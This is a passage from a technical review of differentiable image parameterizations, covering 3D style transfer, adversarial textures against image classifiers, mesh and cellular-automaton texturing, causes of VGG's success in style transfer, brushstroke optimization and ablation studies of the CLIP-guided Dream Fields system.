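The stop function passes its input forward unchanged but blocks the gradient during backpropagation. The two copies of $G_t$ cancel in the forward pass, so the loss uses the average $\bar{G}_t$. Only the first $G_t$ contributes during backpropagation, so the loss gradient, evaluated at the average, reaches the current view at full strength.

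Rendering many views at each step would also balance the style across the object, but it would need much more memory. The running average stores only the Gram matrices, whose size depends on the number of channels, not pixels. According to the article, the same technique allows style transfer on flat images of more than 10 million pixels with a single consumer graphics card.

In the published examples, the bunny styled after *The Starry Night* has swirling brushstrokes but keeps a warm orange tint from its original fur. Starlike swirls appear where its eyes were, and with a Kandinsky painting the eyes become abstract shapes that still resemble eyes. The content loss has less to preserve on plainer objects such as the skull, where its effect is easiest to see in the sutures, the fine lines between the bones.

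Mordvintsev and colleagues also had a bunny, textured in the style of a work by Fernand Léger, 3D printed in full-color sandstone. The print shows that other tools can use the finished texture, which is an ordinary image file. It doesn't test how a network responds to the object. That would require photographing the print and running the photographs through a classifier.

### Adversarial objects

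Athalye and colleagues did carry out that test. They optimized textures with the same kind of gradient a year before the Distill article, which acknowledges the similarity, but their aim was to make an object that people recognize and a classifier gets wrong. For a target class $y$, they maximized the average over random views of

$$\log P(y \mid \text{view}) - \lambda \, d$$

where $d$ is the visible color difference between the object with its new texture and the original object from the same viewpoint. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the texture closer to the original. They call the method Expectation Over Transformation.

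The experiments used ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, with 20 randomly chosen target classes for each. The random views covered every rotation and varied in distance, position, lighting and background color. Each step averaged over 40 views, but as few as eight were new because new poses took a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues then tested each of the 200 textures on 100 new random views.

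| | Classified correctly | Classified as the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original textures, rendered | 68.8% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial textures, rendered | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 10% | 59% |

The 83.4% is an average with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, so some objects were classified as the target far less often. The last two rows come from 100 photographs of each printed object. The optimization for the prints also included random camera noise, changes in brightness and errors in the printed colors. The photographer walked around the objects instead of sampling viewpoints at random, and two objects are too few to establish how reliable printed textures are. When the classifier missed the target, it often predicted a class related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

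These results show that a texture can influence a classifier from almost any direction, including in the real world. Random transformations tend to favor recognizable patterns, but the turtle kept its high "rifle" score under every rotation while still looking like a turtle. In feature visualization, a high score from many viewpoints therefore doesn't guarantee that people will recognize what the classifier responds to. However, the penalty on visible change kept these textures close to the originals, so a texture optimized without it might look more like its target.

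### Moving the vertices

Two other groups optimized the shape of the mesh. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) optimized vertices and textures together, while *Paparazzi* (Liu, Tao and Jacobson, 2018) optimized only the vertices, on untextured objects. The table compares both with the two texture methods.

| Work | What the optimizer adjusts | Source of the gradient | Measurements |
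| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* | Texture | Texture lookup | None |
| Athalye and colleagues | Texture | Texture lookup | Classification of new views and photographs |
| Kato and colleagues | Vertices and textures | Approximate movement of triangle edges, plus texture lookup | Accuracy of reconstructed shapes |
| *Paparazzi* | Vertices | Change in shading as triangles tilt | Running time, and the loss in one fixed view |

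Vertices are harder to optimize because a standard renderer gives each pixel the color of the nearest triangle that covers its center. Moving a vertex slightly usually doesn't change which triangle each pixel shows. If each triangle has a fixed color, the image stays the same and the gradient is zero. When an edge crosses the center of a pixel, that pixel's color changes abruptly.

Kato and colleagues replace the jump in a pixel's brightness with a slope during backpropagation. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2, and a vertex would have to move three pixels to the right for a triangle with a brightness of 0.8 to cover it. The renderer treats this as a steady rise of $0.6/3 = 0.2$ per pixel of movement. It uses this slope only if a brighter pixel would improve the objective, and otherwise passes back zero. The forward pass still renders sharp edges.

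"Neural 3D Mesh Renderer" tests its renderer, which uses an approximate gradient, by training a network to reconstruct an object's shape from a single image. The network deformed a sphere with 642 vertices until its outlines matched the object's. The overlap with the true shape, measured as shared volume divided by combined volume, averaged 0.602, compared with 0.574 for an earlier method that built shapes from small cubes. The new method did better in 10 of 13 object categories. This is good evidence that the approximate gradient is useful for matching outlines, but the test used no textures and provides little evidence about visualizing a classifier.

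Kato and colleagues showed only pictures for style transfer and a 3D version of DeepDream. After 1,000 DeepDream steps on a GoogLeNet layer, a nose and eyes appeared on the bunny's face, and the spout of a teapot grew into a bird's head. Their content loss for style transfer measures how far the vertices have moved and doesn't preserve the original colors. The Lucid version compares activations, so it can keep the bunny's eyes recognizable. Kato and colleagues also give each triangle a texture only four texels wide, so fine surface detail requires many triangles.

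*Paparazzi* computes an exact gradient from shading instead of edges. Each triangle has a single shade that depends on its angle to the lights, so the shade changes smoothly as a vertex moves and tilts the triangle. Moving a vertex perpendicular to the triangle by a small distance $\epsilon$ tilts it by $\epsilon/h$ radians, where $h$ is the distance from the vertex to the opposite edge. If $h$ is 0.01, moving the vertex by 0.001 tilts the triangle by about 6 degrees. Small triangles therefore change appearance with very little movement. The gradient calculation ignores changes in which triangles are visible, but the program renders the object again at every step, which updates the visible triangles.

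For most image filters, *Paparazzi* lights the object with red, green and blue lights from three directions, so that each color corresponds to a different surface angle. With a single light, a bump and a dent can look the same. For style transfer, it uses one white light and converts the painting to gray, which leaves only the brushstrokes for the optimizer to reproduce as relief on the surface.

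Stylizing a mesh by moving its vertices is slow. *Algorithms for Data-Driven Geometric Stylization & Acceleration* (Liu, 2022) reports that one style transfer with 143,000 vertices and 10,000 steps took 390 minutes. On average, each step took 0.03 seconds to compute the style gradient, 0.48 seconds to pass it to the vertices and 1.73 seconds to repair the mesh. The repairs keep the surface from passing through itself and replace badly shaped triangles. A texture optimized on a fixed mesh doesn't need them. Both methods have trouble with hidden surfaces. *Paparazzi*, for example, can't edit deep cavities such as the inside of an alligator's mouth.

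The Distill article suggested optimizing materials and vertex positions as next steps, and general tools soon supported both. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) describes a mesh renderer that computes gradients for all its inputs, including the camera and the lights. *Extracting Triangular 3D Models, Materials, and Lighting From Images* (2021) optimizes an object's materials, lighting and shape together, including how the mesh's triangles connect. It optimizes these to match pictures of a real or virtual object from several sides, whereas later text-to-3D systems optimize whole scenes or textures against CLIP or a diffusion model.

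### Textures from cellular automata

A local rule can also generate a texture. In a cellular automaton, each cell holds a few numbers and repeatedly updates them using only its own values and its neighbors'. All cells follow the same rule, which in a neural cellular automaton is a small neural network. Some of a cell's numbers are its color, and the rest let it pass information to its neighbors. The parameters $\theta$ are the network's weights, and $g(\theta)$ is the image after many updates. Every update is differentiable, so gradients can pass back through all of them to the weights.

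Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Organising Textures*, trained neural cellular automata to produce textures that strongly activate parts of a pretrained vision network. This is feature visualization under an unusual constraint, because all the cells follow the same rule and none has access to its position. The automaton can readily produce a pattern that is similar everywhere, but it has no simple way to place one dog in the middle of a picture. This suits a channel objective, which favors repeated patterns anyway. Mordvintsev, Niklasson and Randazzo (2021), in *Texture Generation with Neural Cellular Automata*, likewise argue that the inductive biases of these automata suit textures.

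*μNCA* (Mordvintsev and Niklasson, 2021) produced complex textures using cellular automata whose rules have only a few hundred learned parameters. Lucid's mesh texture has thousands of times as many values, 3,145,728 (1,024 × 1,024 texels in three colors). But Lucid's texture can give each part of an object a different appearance, while a small automaton repeats the same kind of pattern.

These automata used regular grids, so they would still need a UV map to put their textures on an object. *Mesh Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) avoids the map by making every vertex of the mesh a cell, whose neighbors are the vertices it shares an edge with. On a square grid, a cell can use fixed filters to compare its left and right neighbors. A mesh vertex may have any number of neighbors in any direction, so the automaton, called MeshNCA, combines their values in four ways. One weights all the neighbors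 equally. The other three weight them by their direction along the x, y and z axes, regardless of distance, so neighbors on opposite sides count with opposite signs. An earlier automaton for meshes used only the equal weighting, which carries no information about direction and limited the textures it could learn.

MeshNCA learns its rule on one mesh, a sphere made of triangles, and then applies it to other meshes in real time without further training. The Lucid method has to optimize a new texture for every object. MeshNCA's training target can be a sample image or a text prompt, and the paper reports better quality and generalization than other methods of 3D texture synthesis. For feature visualization, however, a trained rule may not have the same effect on the network when applied to a new object. A rule that activates a channel on a sphere might activate it less on a bunny, where the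 outline and the visible parts of the pattern are different.

Using vertices as cells also ties the amount of detail to the number of vertices. The 143,000 vertices in *Paparazzi*'s style transfer would provide only as many colored points as a flat image of about 378 × 378 pixels. A newer approach gives each cell a small coordinate network that fills in the colors around it. In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, esychology announced automata of this kind that run at high-definition resolution in real time, with demonstrations of surface materials and cloudlike 3D textures. The post includes interactive examples but no measurements. On a mesh, this approach could allow detail finer than the spacing of the vertices.

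## Controlled comparisons of style transfer across network architectures

In 2018, nearly everyone doing neural style transfer used a version of VGG, the classifier that Gatys and colleagues had chosen in 2015. Other networks classified photographs more accurately, but style transfer with them consistently worked poorly. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* calls this a mystery and gives three possible explanations:

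- VGG is very large, so it may keep information about an image that other networks discard because it doesn't help with classification.
- Other networks reduce the image's resolution more aggressively and lose spatial information.
- Most modern networks have checkerboard patterns in their gradients, which could make the stylized image harder to optimize. This was the authors' own suspicion.

A new parameterization can't bring back information that a network has discarded, but it can make the optimizer less sensitive to a noisy gradient.

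### Where the checkerboards come from

Like GoogLeNet's first layer, other strided convolutions (those whose filters move more than one pixel at a time) can cover pixels unevenly and so give some more gradient than others. Smaller filters can make the imbalance worse. If a three-pixel-wide filter moves two pixels at a time, the number of positions covering a pixel alternates between one and two along each axis. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many gradient contributions as others, compared with nearly twice as many in GoogLeNet.

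Even coverage doesn't always prevent the pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with a stride of two, which covers every pixel once. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so when the objective is the sum of the outputs, three pixels in each block have a gradient of 1 and the fourth has a gradient of −1. The pattern is most extreme when a filter is one pixel wide and has a stride of two, because it passes gradient to only a quarter of the positions. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such filters, according to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023).

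Max pooling also adds noise to gradients. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that ResNet-50's gradients had more high-frequency power with max pooling than with average pooling. Some high-frequency power remained with average pooling, perhaps because of the strided convolutions.

VGG avoids most of this. Its 3×3 filters move one pixel at a time, so every pixel away from the border falls under nine filter positions. It reduces resolution only by pooling, and Gatys and colleagues used average pooling, which divides the gradient equally among four positions.

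Uneven gradients can leave visible marks in an image. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* describes image generators trained against a second network that judges their output. The generated images had strong patterns that repeated every two pixels when the judging network's first layer had a stride of two, but the patterns were very mild with an ordinary first layer.

### Three runs on GoogLeNet

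The code published with *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* tests how the parameterization affects style transfer with GoogLeNet. It redraws a photograph of Big Ben in the style of *The Starry Night*. The content loss uses the layer mixed3b, and the style loss uses conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed4a, mixed4b and mixed4c. Every run uses the same losses and lasts 512 steps.

| Parameters | Random transforms | Result, judged by eye |
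| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colors | Yes | Convincing style transfer |
| Pixels | Yes | Traces of both images, but much worse |
| Pixels | No | Traces of both images, with checkerboard patterns |

The first two runs differ only in the parameterization, so this is a controlled comparison, although the change affects both the frequency scaling and the colors. No run uses Fourier coefficients without transforms, so the comparison doesn't show whether the parameterization is enough by itself. All runs use the same optimizer settings, which may suit Fourier coefficients better than pixels. The comparison covers one architecture and one pair of images, with no VGG run.

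Fourier scaling slows the growth of all fine patterns, whether they come from strided layers or from something the network has learned, so the runs don't show that checkerboards were the cause either.

### Adversarially robust networks

Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, suggested that the cause lies in what the networks learn. Classifiers partly rely on non-robust features, which help predict the right class but can change completely after edits to the image that are too small for a person to notice. If a style loss depends on such features, the optimizer can lower it without making the image look more like the painting. In a graph by Ilyas and colleagues, VGG seemed to pick up fewer of ResNet-50's non-robust features than other networks did. This would also explain why random transforms help, since fragile patterns may not survive them.

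Nakano tested the idea with two copies of ResNet-50, one with ordinary weights and one with weights from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. The rest of the code was the same. For each image, Nakano tried a small grid of settings and picked the best result by hand.

The robust network produced much better pictures, which matched those from VGG-19 at first glance but were noisier on closer inspection. Textures optimized from random noise had severe artifacts with the robust network and mild ones with VGG-19. The artifacts therefore seem to be a separate problem that robust training does not solve.

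It was less clear that robustness explained VGG's success. VGG is only slightly more robust than ResNet, while AlexNet, an older classifier, is more robust than VGG but had a poor reputation for style transfer. In a reply published with Nakano's article, Ilyas and colleagues got AlexNet to work by using its early layers, though with some checkerboard patterns. They also found that an ordinary ResNet works well for the content loss, so the difficulty lies in the style loss. They then measured the robustness of individual layers:

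$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\left[\max_{x'} \lVert f(x') - f(x_1) \rVert\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2}\left[\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert\right]}$$

Here $f$ gives a layer's activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different photographs, and $x'$ is a slightly altered copy of $x_1$. If, on average, the worst small alteration changes the activations by 3 and the activations for two different photographs differ by 10, then $R$ is 0.3. A lower $R$ means a more robust layer.

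The first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet-50. When the style loss used only one layer, style transfer with VGG and AlexNet worked for early layers but failed for late ones. Early layers also respond to smaller and simpler patterns, so this result alone doesn't show that robustness is the cause. Better evidence for the role of robustness is that the robust ResNet transferred some style even when the loss used only its last layer.

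### Residual connections and peaked activations

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, looked for the cause in the architecture. ResNets have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Wang and colleagues gave several networks random weights, so that training could play no part, and changed one group of components at a time:

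1. The original ResNet-50 failed to stylize the photograph.
2. Removing its residual connections improved the result drastically.
3. Adding VGG-like filters, blocks and pooling brought it a little closer to VGG.
4. Putting residual connections back into this VGG-like network undid all the gains.

The last step makes this a stronger test than removal alone, though Wang and colleagues judged these images by eye.

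They attribute this to residual connections, which let large activations build up. The input to a block has passed through a rectifier, so it is never negative, and a large value stays large unless the block subtracts from it. In deep layers, a few channels dominate the Gram matrix. Suppose the painting's Gram matrix has one entry of 10,000 and another of 100. A 5% error in the large entry adds $500^2 = 250{,}000$ to the squared style loss, while missing the small entry completely adds only $100^2 = 10{,}000$. The optimizer therefore reproduces a few dominant patterns and neglects the rest.

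Moving the residual connection earlier in the block might reduce this buildup, but one such variant lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 62%. Wang and colleagues changed the losses instead of the network. They passed each layer's activations through a softmax, which replaces every value $F_i$ with $e^{F_i}/\sum_j e^{F_j}$. For each comparison, 30 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chose which of two images looked more like the painting. The table gives the share who chose the image made with the softmax.

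| Comparison | Trained weights | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, with softmax or without | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Wide ResNet, with softmax or without | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| Inception-v3, with softmax or without | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| VGG-19, with softmax or without | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50 with softmax or VGG-19 without | 66.7% | 76.7% |

This is good evidence that the change makes images look more like the painting. Workers weren't asked about the photograph's content, so an image could also win by obscuring it.

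The reason the softmax works is less certain. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying the activations by a constant below 0.1 also worked. Scaling doesn't flatten the peaks, because an activation ten times as large as its neighbor stays so. But a factor of 0.1 divides the content loss by 100 and the style loss by 10,000, which changes the balance between them and can change the optimizer's steps.

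Their measure of peakedness also depends on scale. It is an entropy that should be near 0 when one activation dominates and 1 when all are equal, but it is computed after a softmax, so activations of 10 and 0 score about 0.001, while 1 and 0 score 0.84. Some of the improvement may therefore come from scale rather than flatter activations.

### Random weights

Experiments with random weights also show how much of VGG's success depends on training. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) produced convincing style transfer with a VGG network that had never been trained on ImageNet. However, the researchers drew several sets of random weights for each layer and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey.

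Du (2020) objected that this selection is a weak form of training in *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?* Du used random VGG-19 weights without selecting among them, and the results were almost as good as with trained weights. Random weights of only +0.1 and −0.1 worked about as well as the best continuous distribution. Trained weights reduced to two values gave visibly better images than random weights did, so training still contributes something.

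Du also found that the content loss is hardly necessary if the optimizer starts from the photograph, because the result keeps the photograph's layout anyway. These findings all rely on visual comparison and cover only VGG-19.

An untrained network hasn't learned any features, so VGG doesn't need learned robust features for style transfer. The outputs of its random layers may still change little when the image changes slightly, but neither study measured this.

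### Wider comparisons

The difference between VGG and other networks may be smaller than it seemed in 2018. In *Is Bigger Always Better?*, An, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the method of Gatys and colleagues with 28 architectures on 1,092 pairs of photographs and styles. They picked several architectures whose results looked good and asked people to rank the results from five of them.

| Network | Mean rank (lower is better) | Times ranked first, out of 2,072 |
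| --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 2.88 | 403 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.91 | 408 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.95 | 413 |
| VGG-19 | 2.99 | 419 |
| ResNet-34 | 3.06 | 429 |

An and colleagues conclude that none of the networks is significantly better than the others. Random rankings would put each network first about 414 times, so these numbers are consistent with networks of equal quality, but also with inattentive judges. Including an obviously poor network would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

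If the networks are about equal, none of the explanations is sufficient by itself. MobileNetV2 needs about 1/76 of VGG-19's computation, so a large network isn't necessary. MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34 both have residual connections, and ResNet-34 also has the one-pixel strided filters. GoogLeNet did well here without a Fourier parameterization, though it did badly with a pixel parameterization in the Lucid runs. Differences in layers, losses and optimizer settings may explain the discrepancy.

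Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, asked people to judge 864 images from 12 methods and collected 34,608 votes. The method of Gatys and colleagues had the highest average score for overall preference, ahead of much newer methods and ChatGPT, though its quality varied widely between images.

Deng and colleagues also trained small models to predict these preferences from the activations of a frozen network. Overall, VGG-11 worked best as the frozen network, ahead of ResNets and vision transformers. This suggests that VGG's activations contain information about style that matters to people, but the experiment didn't test whether optimizing an image against VGG gives better results.

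The same study gives a reason not to compare networks by their final style loss. The Gram matrix loss had an average rank correlation of only 0.04 with people's style rankings of images made by the same method. Those images used different paintings, whose Gram matrices can differ greatly in magnitude, so the loss might match people's rankings better if the painting were held fixed.

### Separating the explanations

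Several of these explanations can be true at once. ResNet-50 has uneven gradients, fragile features and residual connections, and addressing one may improve the image enough to hide the effects of the others. Some remedies also act on more than one cause. Random transforms weaken both checkerboards and fragile patterns, and robust training might also make activations less peaked.

An experiment could separate the causes by building ResNet-50 with and without residual connections, and with either strided layers or average pooling. Each version would have both ordinary and robust training. The researchers would then run style transfer with pixels and with Fourier coefficients, using the original, rescaled and softmax activations. Each combination would need the same amount of tuning, and people would need to judge both style and content. The explanations predict different results:

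- If checkerboards are the main cause, average pooling should help a lot with pixels but little with Fourier coefficients.
- If fragile features are the main cause, robust training should help even in networks with average pooling and no residual connections.
- If peaked activations are the main cause, removing residual connections should help with either parameterization, and the softmax should help more than rescaling.

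Wang and colleagues compared a stride of two with max pooling and found that residual connections mattered more. But max pooling also produces noisy gradients, so their comparison provides little evidence about checkerboard patterns.

### Brushstrokes instead of pixels

Other researchers kept VGG and its losses and replaced the pixels with something much further from them than Fourier coefficients. Kotovenko, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Style Transfer*, optimized brushstrokes. Each stroke has 12 parameters for its location, color, width and shape, so 5,000 strokes have 60,000. The shape is a quadratic Bézier curve:

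$$B(t) = (1-t)^2 P_0 + 2(1-t)t\,P_1 + t^2 P_2$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from $P_0$ to $P_2$ and bends toward $P_1$. The renderer measures the distance from each pixel to points along the curve. If this distance is less than the stroke's width, the pixel takes the stroke's color. Where strokes overlap, the pixel takes the color of the nearest one.

These yes-or-no decisions would give a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the renderer softens them with a sigmoid. For example, a pixel 6 units from the curve of a stroke with width 5 would normally be outside the stroke, but the sigmoid gives it a weight of $\sigma(5 - 6) = 0.27$. Widening the stroke by 1 raises the weight to 0.5, so the gradient with respect to width is no longer zero. The optimizer can also move a whole stroke across the canvas, whereas a pixel optimizer can only fade a mark in one place and build it up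 in another.

Kotovenko and colleagues tested whether a network trained to identify painters would assign each image to the artist whose style it imitated. They also had ten people look at four small crops at a time and pick out those they thought came from real paintings. Both scores are averages over eight styles.

| Images | Assigned to the right artist by the network | Judged real by people |
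| --- | --- | --- |
| Gatys and colleagues (pixels) | 38.9% | 13.9% |
| AST, a trained style transfer network | 45.1% | 14.6% |
| Brushstrokes | 58.8% | 26.8% |
| Real paintings | 68.7% | Not reported |

The brushstrokes did clearly better on both measures, but the comparison with pixels isn't fully controlled. After optimizing the strokes, Kotovenko and colleagues ran the ordinary pixel method on the result to blend the strokes and add texture. A fairer baseline would run the pixel method twice. Judging small crops also favors convincing paint texture over a well-composed picture.

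The painting program MyPaint isn't differentiable, so Nakano (2019), in *Neural Painters*, trained a neural network to imitate its brushstrokes and passed gradients through that network instead. One version smudged the strokes, while another, trained against a network that classified strokes as real or imitated, reproduced their rough texture better.

Nakano used these strokes to visualize ImageNet classes such as pandas, pineapples and violins. Optimizing against several classifiers at once reduced the influence of each one's quirks. The images varied a lot with the number of strokes, the imitation network and the choice of classifiers. The paper shows selected examples and doesn't test whether people recognize them.

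Nakano also tried style transfer with only the content loss, so the style came from the strokes. The result looks painted even though the optimization used no painting as a reference.

A learned brush can introduce its own errors. MyPaint has only ten brush sizes, but a network trained to imitate it also accepts sizes in between. When Nakano trained a second network to paint with such a brush, it relied on strokes slightly thicker than MyPaint could make, so the pictures changed when MyPaint redrew them. The renderer by Kotovenko and colleagues avoids this problem because it computes each stroke from explicit geometry.

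## Ablation studies of 3D scenes optimized against CLIP

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* presented its demonstrations without scores. In December 2021, a system called Dream Fields reused several of the paper's ideas to turn a caption into a 3D object. It combines two earlier inventions, CLIP and neural radiance fields. Its developers ran ablation studies, adding, removing or replacing one component at a time to measure how much each helped.

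### How CLIP scores a caption

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. The score for an image and a text is the cosine similarity of their two lists, which is at most 1.

Each step of CLIP's training takes 32,768 images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. The optimizer raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the roughly one billion false ones, so CLIP learns to rank captions. The model multiplies similarities by up to 100 before converting them into probabilities, so a lead of just 0.05 can make one caption about 150 times as likely as another. Useful scores lie in a narrow range. *Text2Mesh* (Michel, Bar-On and colleagues,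 2021) scored a 3D camel from all directions, and the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.35.

CLIP comes in several sizes. B/32 and B/16 are vision transformers with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, and L/14 is a larger model with 14-pixel patches.

### Volume rendering

*NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan et al., 2020) introduced the neural radiance field to reconstruct real scenes from photographs. A coordinate network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a color and a density. The density is zero in empty space and high where the point blocks most light.

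To color a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through the scene and divides it into short segments. Segment $i$ has density $\sigma_i$, length $\delta_i$ and color $c_i$. Its opacity is $1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}$. The transmittance $T_i$ is the share of light that gets through all the segments in front of it:

$$T_i = e^{-\sum_{j<i} \sigma_j \delta_j}, \qquad C = \sum_i T_i \left(1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}\right) c_i$$

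The table works this out for a ray that passes through thin haze, a nearly solid object and some thinner material behind it.

| Segment | $\sigma_i \delta_i$ | Opacity | Transmittance $T_i$ | Brightness | Contribution to the pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haze | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.048 |
| Object | 2.0 | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.8 | 0.626 |
| Material behind | 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.122 | 0.2 | 0.010 |

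The contributions add up to 0.683. The transmittance of the whole ray is $e^{-2.6} = 0.074$, so a white background adds 0.074 and brings the pixel's brightness to 0.757. This calculation applies the blending formula for semi-transparent images once per segment.

Every step is differentiable, and a small change in density anywhere along the ray changes the pixel a little, unless something opaque is in front. The optimizer can therefore add matter in empty space or remove matter that is already there. With a mesh, it can only move the existing surface. Mildenhall and colleagues note that optimizing a mesh from images is often difficult and requires a starting mesh with the right topology.

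### What Dream Fields took from the 2018 article

Mildenhall and colleagues had photographs to match. Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, had only a caption, so they used CLIP's score as the objective. Each step works as follows:

1. The program picks a random direction around the object, with the camera always 30 degrees above the horizontal.
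2. It renders a 168 × 168 picture with 192 points per ray, which takes about 5.4 million evaluations of the coordinate network.
3. It blends the picture with a random background, crops it at random and enlarges it to CLIP's input size.
4. CLIP scores the result against the caption.
5. The gradient passes back through CLIP and the renderer to the network's 280,000 weights, and Adam updates them.

Running 10,000 optimization steps took about 72 minutes on eight Google TPU cores. Jain and colleagues left viewing direction out of the network's inputs because they found no benefit from including it.

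*Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* cites DeepDream and feature visualization as its main inspiration and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) as the closest earlier work. According to the paper, Dream Fields replaces the 2018 article's style and content losses with an image-text score and optimizes an object's geometry as well as its color, whereas the article kept the geometry fixed. Dream Fields also uses the article's random Fourier textures as backgrounds, alongside noise and checkerboards.

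Their control of transparency comes from the article too. The 2018 objective multiplied the original objective by $1 - m$, where $m$ is the mean opacity. In a 3D scene, the mean transmittance $\bar{T}$ of all the rays in a picture takes the place of $1 - m$. Jain and colleagues add it to the CLIP score $s$ instead of multiplying, and stop rewarding it above a target $\tau$:

$$F = s + \lambda \min(\tau, \bar{T})$$

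The target is 0.88, so the object blocks about 12% of the light. In a 168 × 168 picture, that equals an opaque square 58 pixels wide. The target starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.88 over the first 500 steps, because otherwise the whole scene can become transparent.

### CLIP R-Precision

There is no correct 3D shape for "a small green vase displays some small yellow blooms", so Jain and colleagues needed a score that uses only the caption. They chose CLIP R-Precision, which Park, Azadi and colleagues introduced in *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*. A retrieval model matches each generated image to one of a list of captions, and the score is the share of images it matches correctly. Many image generators had been trained against the same retrieval model that was later used to evaluate them, so Park and colleagues switched to CLIP.

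Another experiment compared CLIP's choices with people's, using pairs of captions that differed only in a few words for color or shape. CLIP agreed with people in 52% to 65% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing and 69% to 82% for agreement between people. The score is therefore a weak measure of details such as whether a beak is the right color. The Dream Fields test mostly requires much easier distinctions, such as telling a cake from a bus.

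That test uses 153 captions, each describing mainly one object, from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. Jain and colleagues generated two objects per caption and rendered them from 45 degrees above the horizontal, an angle not used in training. Since CLIP now guided the optimization, they optimized against B/16 and scored the renders with two other models. These were B/32 and LiT, a similar model trained on 3.6 billion captioned images.

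### Transparency needs random backgrounds

The table starts with a simple radiance field and adds one component per row. The standard errors of the B/32 scores for generated objects are between 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points.

| Version | Judged by CLIP B/32 | Judged by LiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple radiance field | 31.4% | 10.8% |
| + smoothed position encoding | 29.7% | 12.4% |
| + higher-frequency Fourier features | 24.2% | 10.5% |
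| + random crops | 25.8% | 10.5% |
| + transmittance loss | 23.7% | 7.6% |
| + random backgrounds | 44.1% | 26.1% |
| + new network architecture | 52.0% | 27.8% |
| + scene bounds | 65.4% | 38.9% |
| + tracking of the object's center | 59.8% | 34.6% |
| Real photographs for the same captions | 77.1% | 75.2% |

The transmittance loss didn't help until random backgrounds were added, which nearly doubled the score. The table has no row for random backgrounds without the loss, but in a later test of the complete system, that combination scored 35.3%, and adding the loss raised this to 62.1%. The later test used LiT as the guide, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the table's, but together the two tests show that each component depends on the other.

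The reason is the same as for flat semi-transparent images. Against a plain white or black background, the optimizer can meet the transmittance target by spreading a thin haze over the whole picture. Random backgrounds show through haze, so the optimizer makes matter opaque to hide them. Random backgrounds alone lead it to fill the entire scene, but adding a transmittance loss limits how much opaque matter it can use, so it concentrates that matter in an object.

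This is the best available measurement of an idea that Mordvintsev and colleagues supported with pictures, though it uses a different objective and a different kind of scene.

### Why the opacity term needs a limit

Jain and colleagues also tested the 2018 product directly, along with other ways to keep a scene sparse. In all these runs, they used random backgrounds, optimized one object per caption against LiT, and evaluated the results with B/32.

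| Control of transparency | CLIP R-Precision |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.3% |
| Product, as in 2018: $s \cdot \bar{T}$ | 34.6% |
| Random noise added to the density | 47.7% |
| Penalty on partly transparent rays | 50.3% |
| Product with a limit: $s \cdot \min(\tau, \bar{T})$ | 62.1% |
| Sum with a limit: $s + \lambda \min(\tau, \bar{T})$ | 62.1% |

With 153 objects, the first two rows differ by a single object. The limit adds 42 objects to the product's total.

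(The paper prints the unlimited product with an extra minus sign, which would reward pictures for not matching the caption. This is probably a misprint, because such a run should score close to zero.)

Jain and colleagues don't explain in detail why the unlimited product failed, but CLIP's narrow range of scores may be the reason. Only percentage changes matter in a product. A neuron's activation may fall almost to zero when its pattern disappears, so removing the pattern greatly lowers the product. A CLIP score falls much less. Suppose an object scores 0.30 at a transmittance of 0.88, and a shrunken version scores 0.28 at 0.95. The products are 0.264 and 0.266, so the optimizer prefers the shrunken version, even though it matches the caption less well. If transmittance counts only up to 0.88, the products are 0.264 and 0.246, and the optimizer prefers the original object, because only the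 CLIP score can raise the product once the scene reaches that limit.

Another problem with the product is that it rewards opacity when the CLIP score is negative, as it did with negative class scores. The sum avoids this because its reward for transparency is $\lambda$ whatever the CLIP score, while transparency is below the limit. Jain and colleagues preferred the sum because it was more stable and less sensitive to settings. Based on R-Precision alone, there is no reason to choose it over the limited product.

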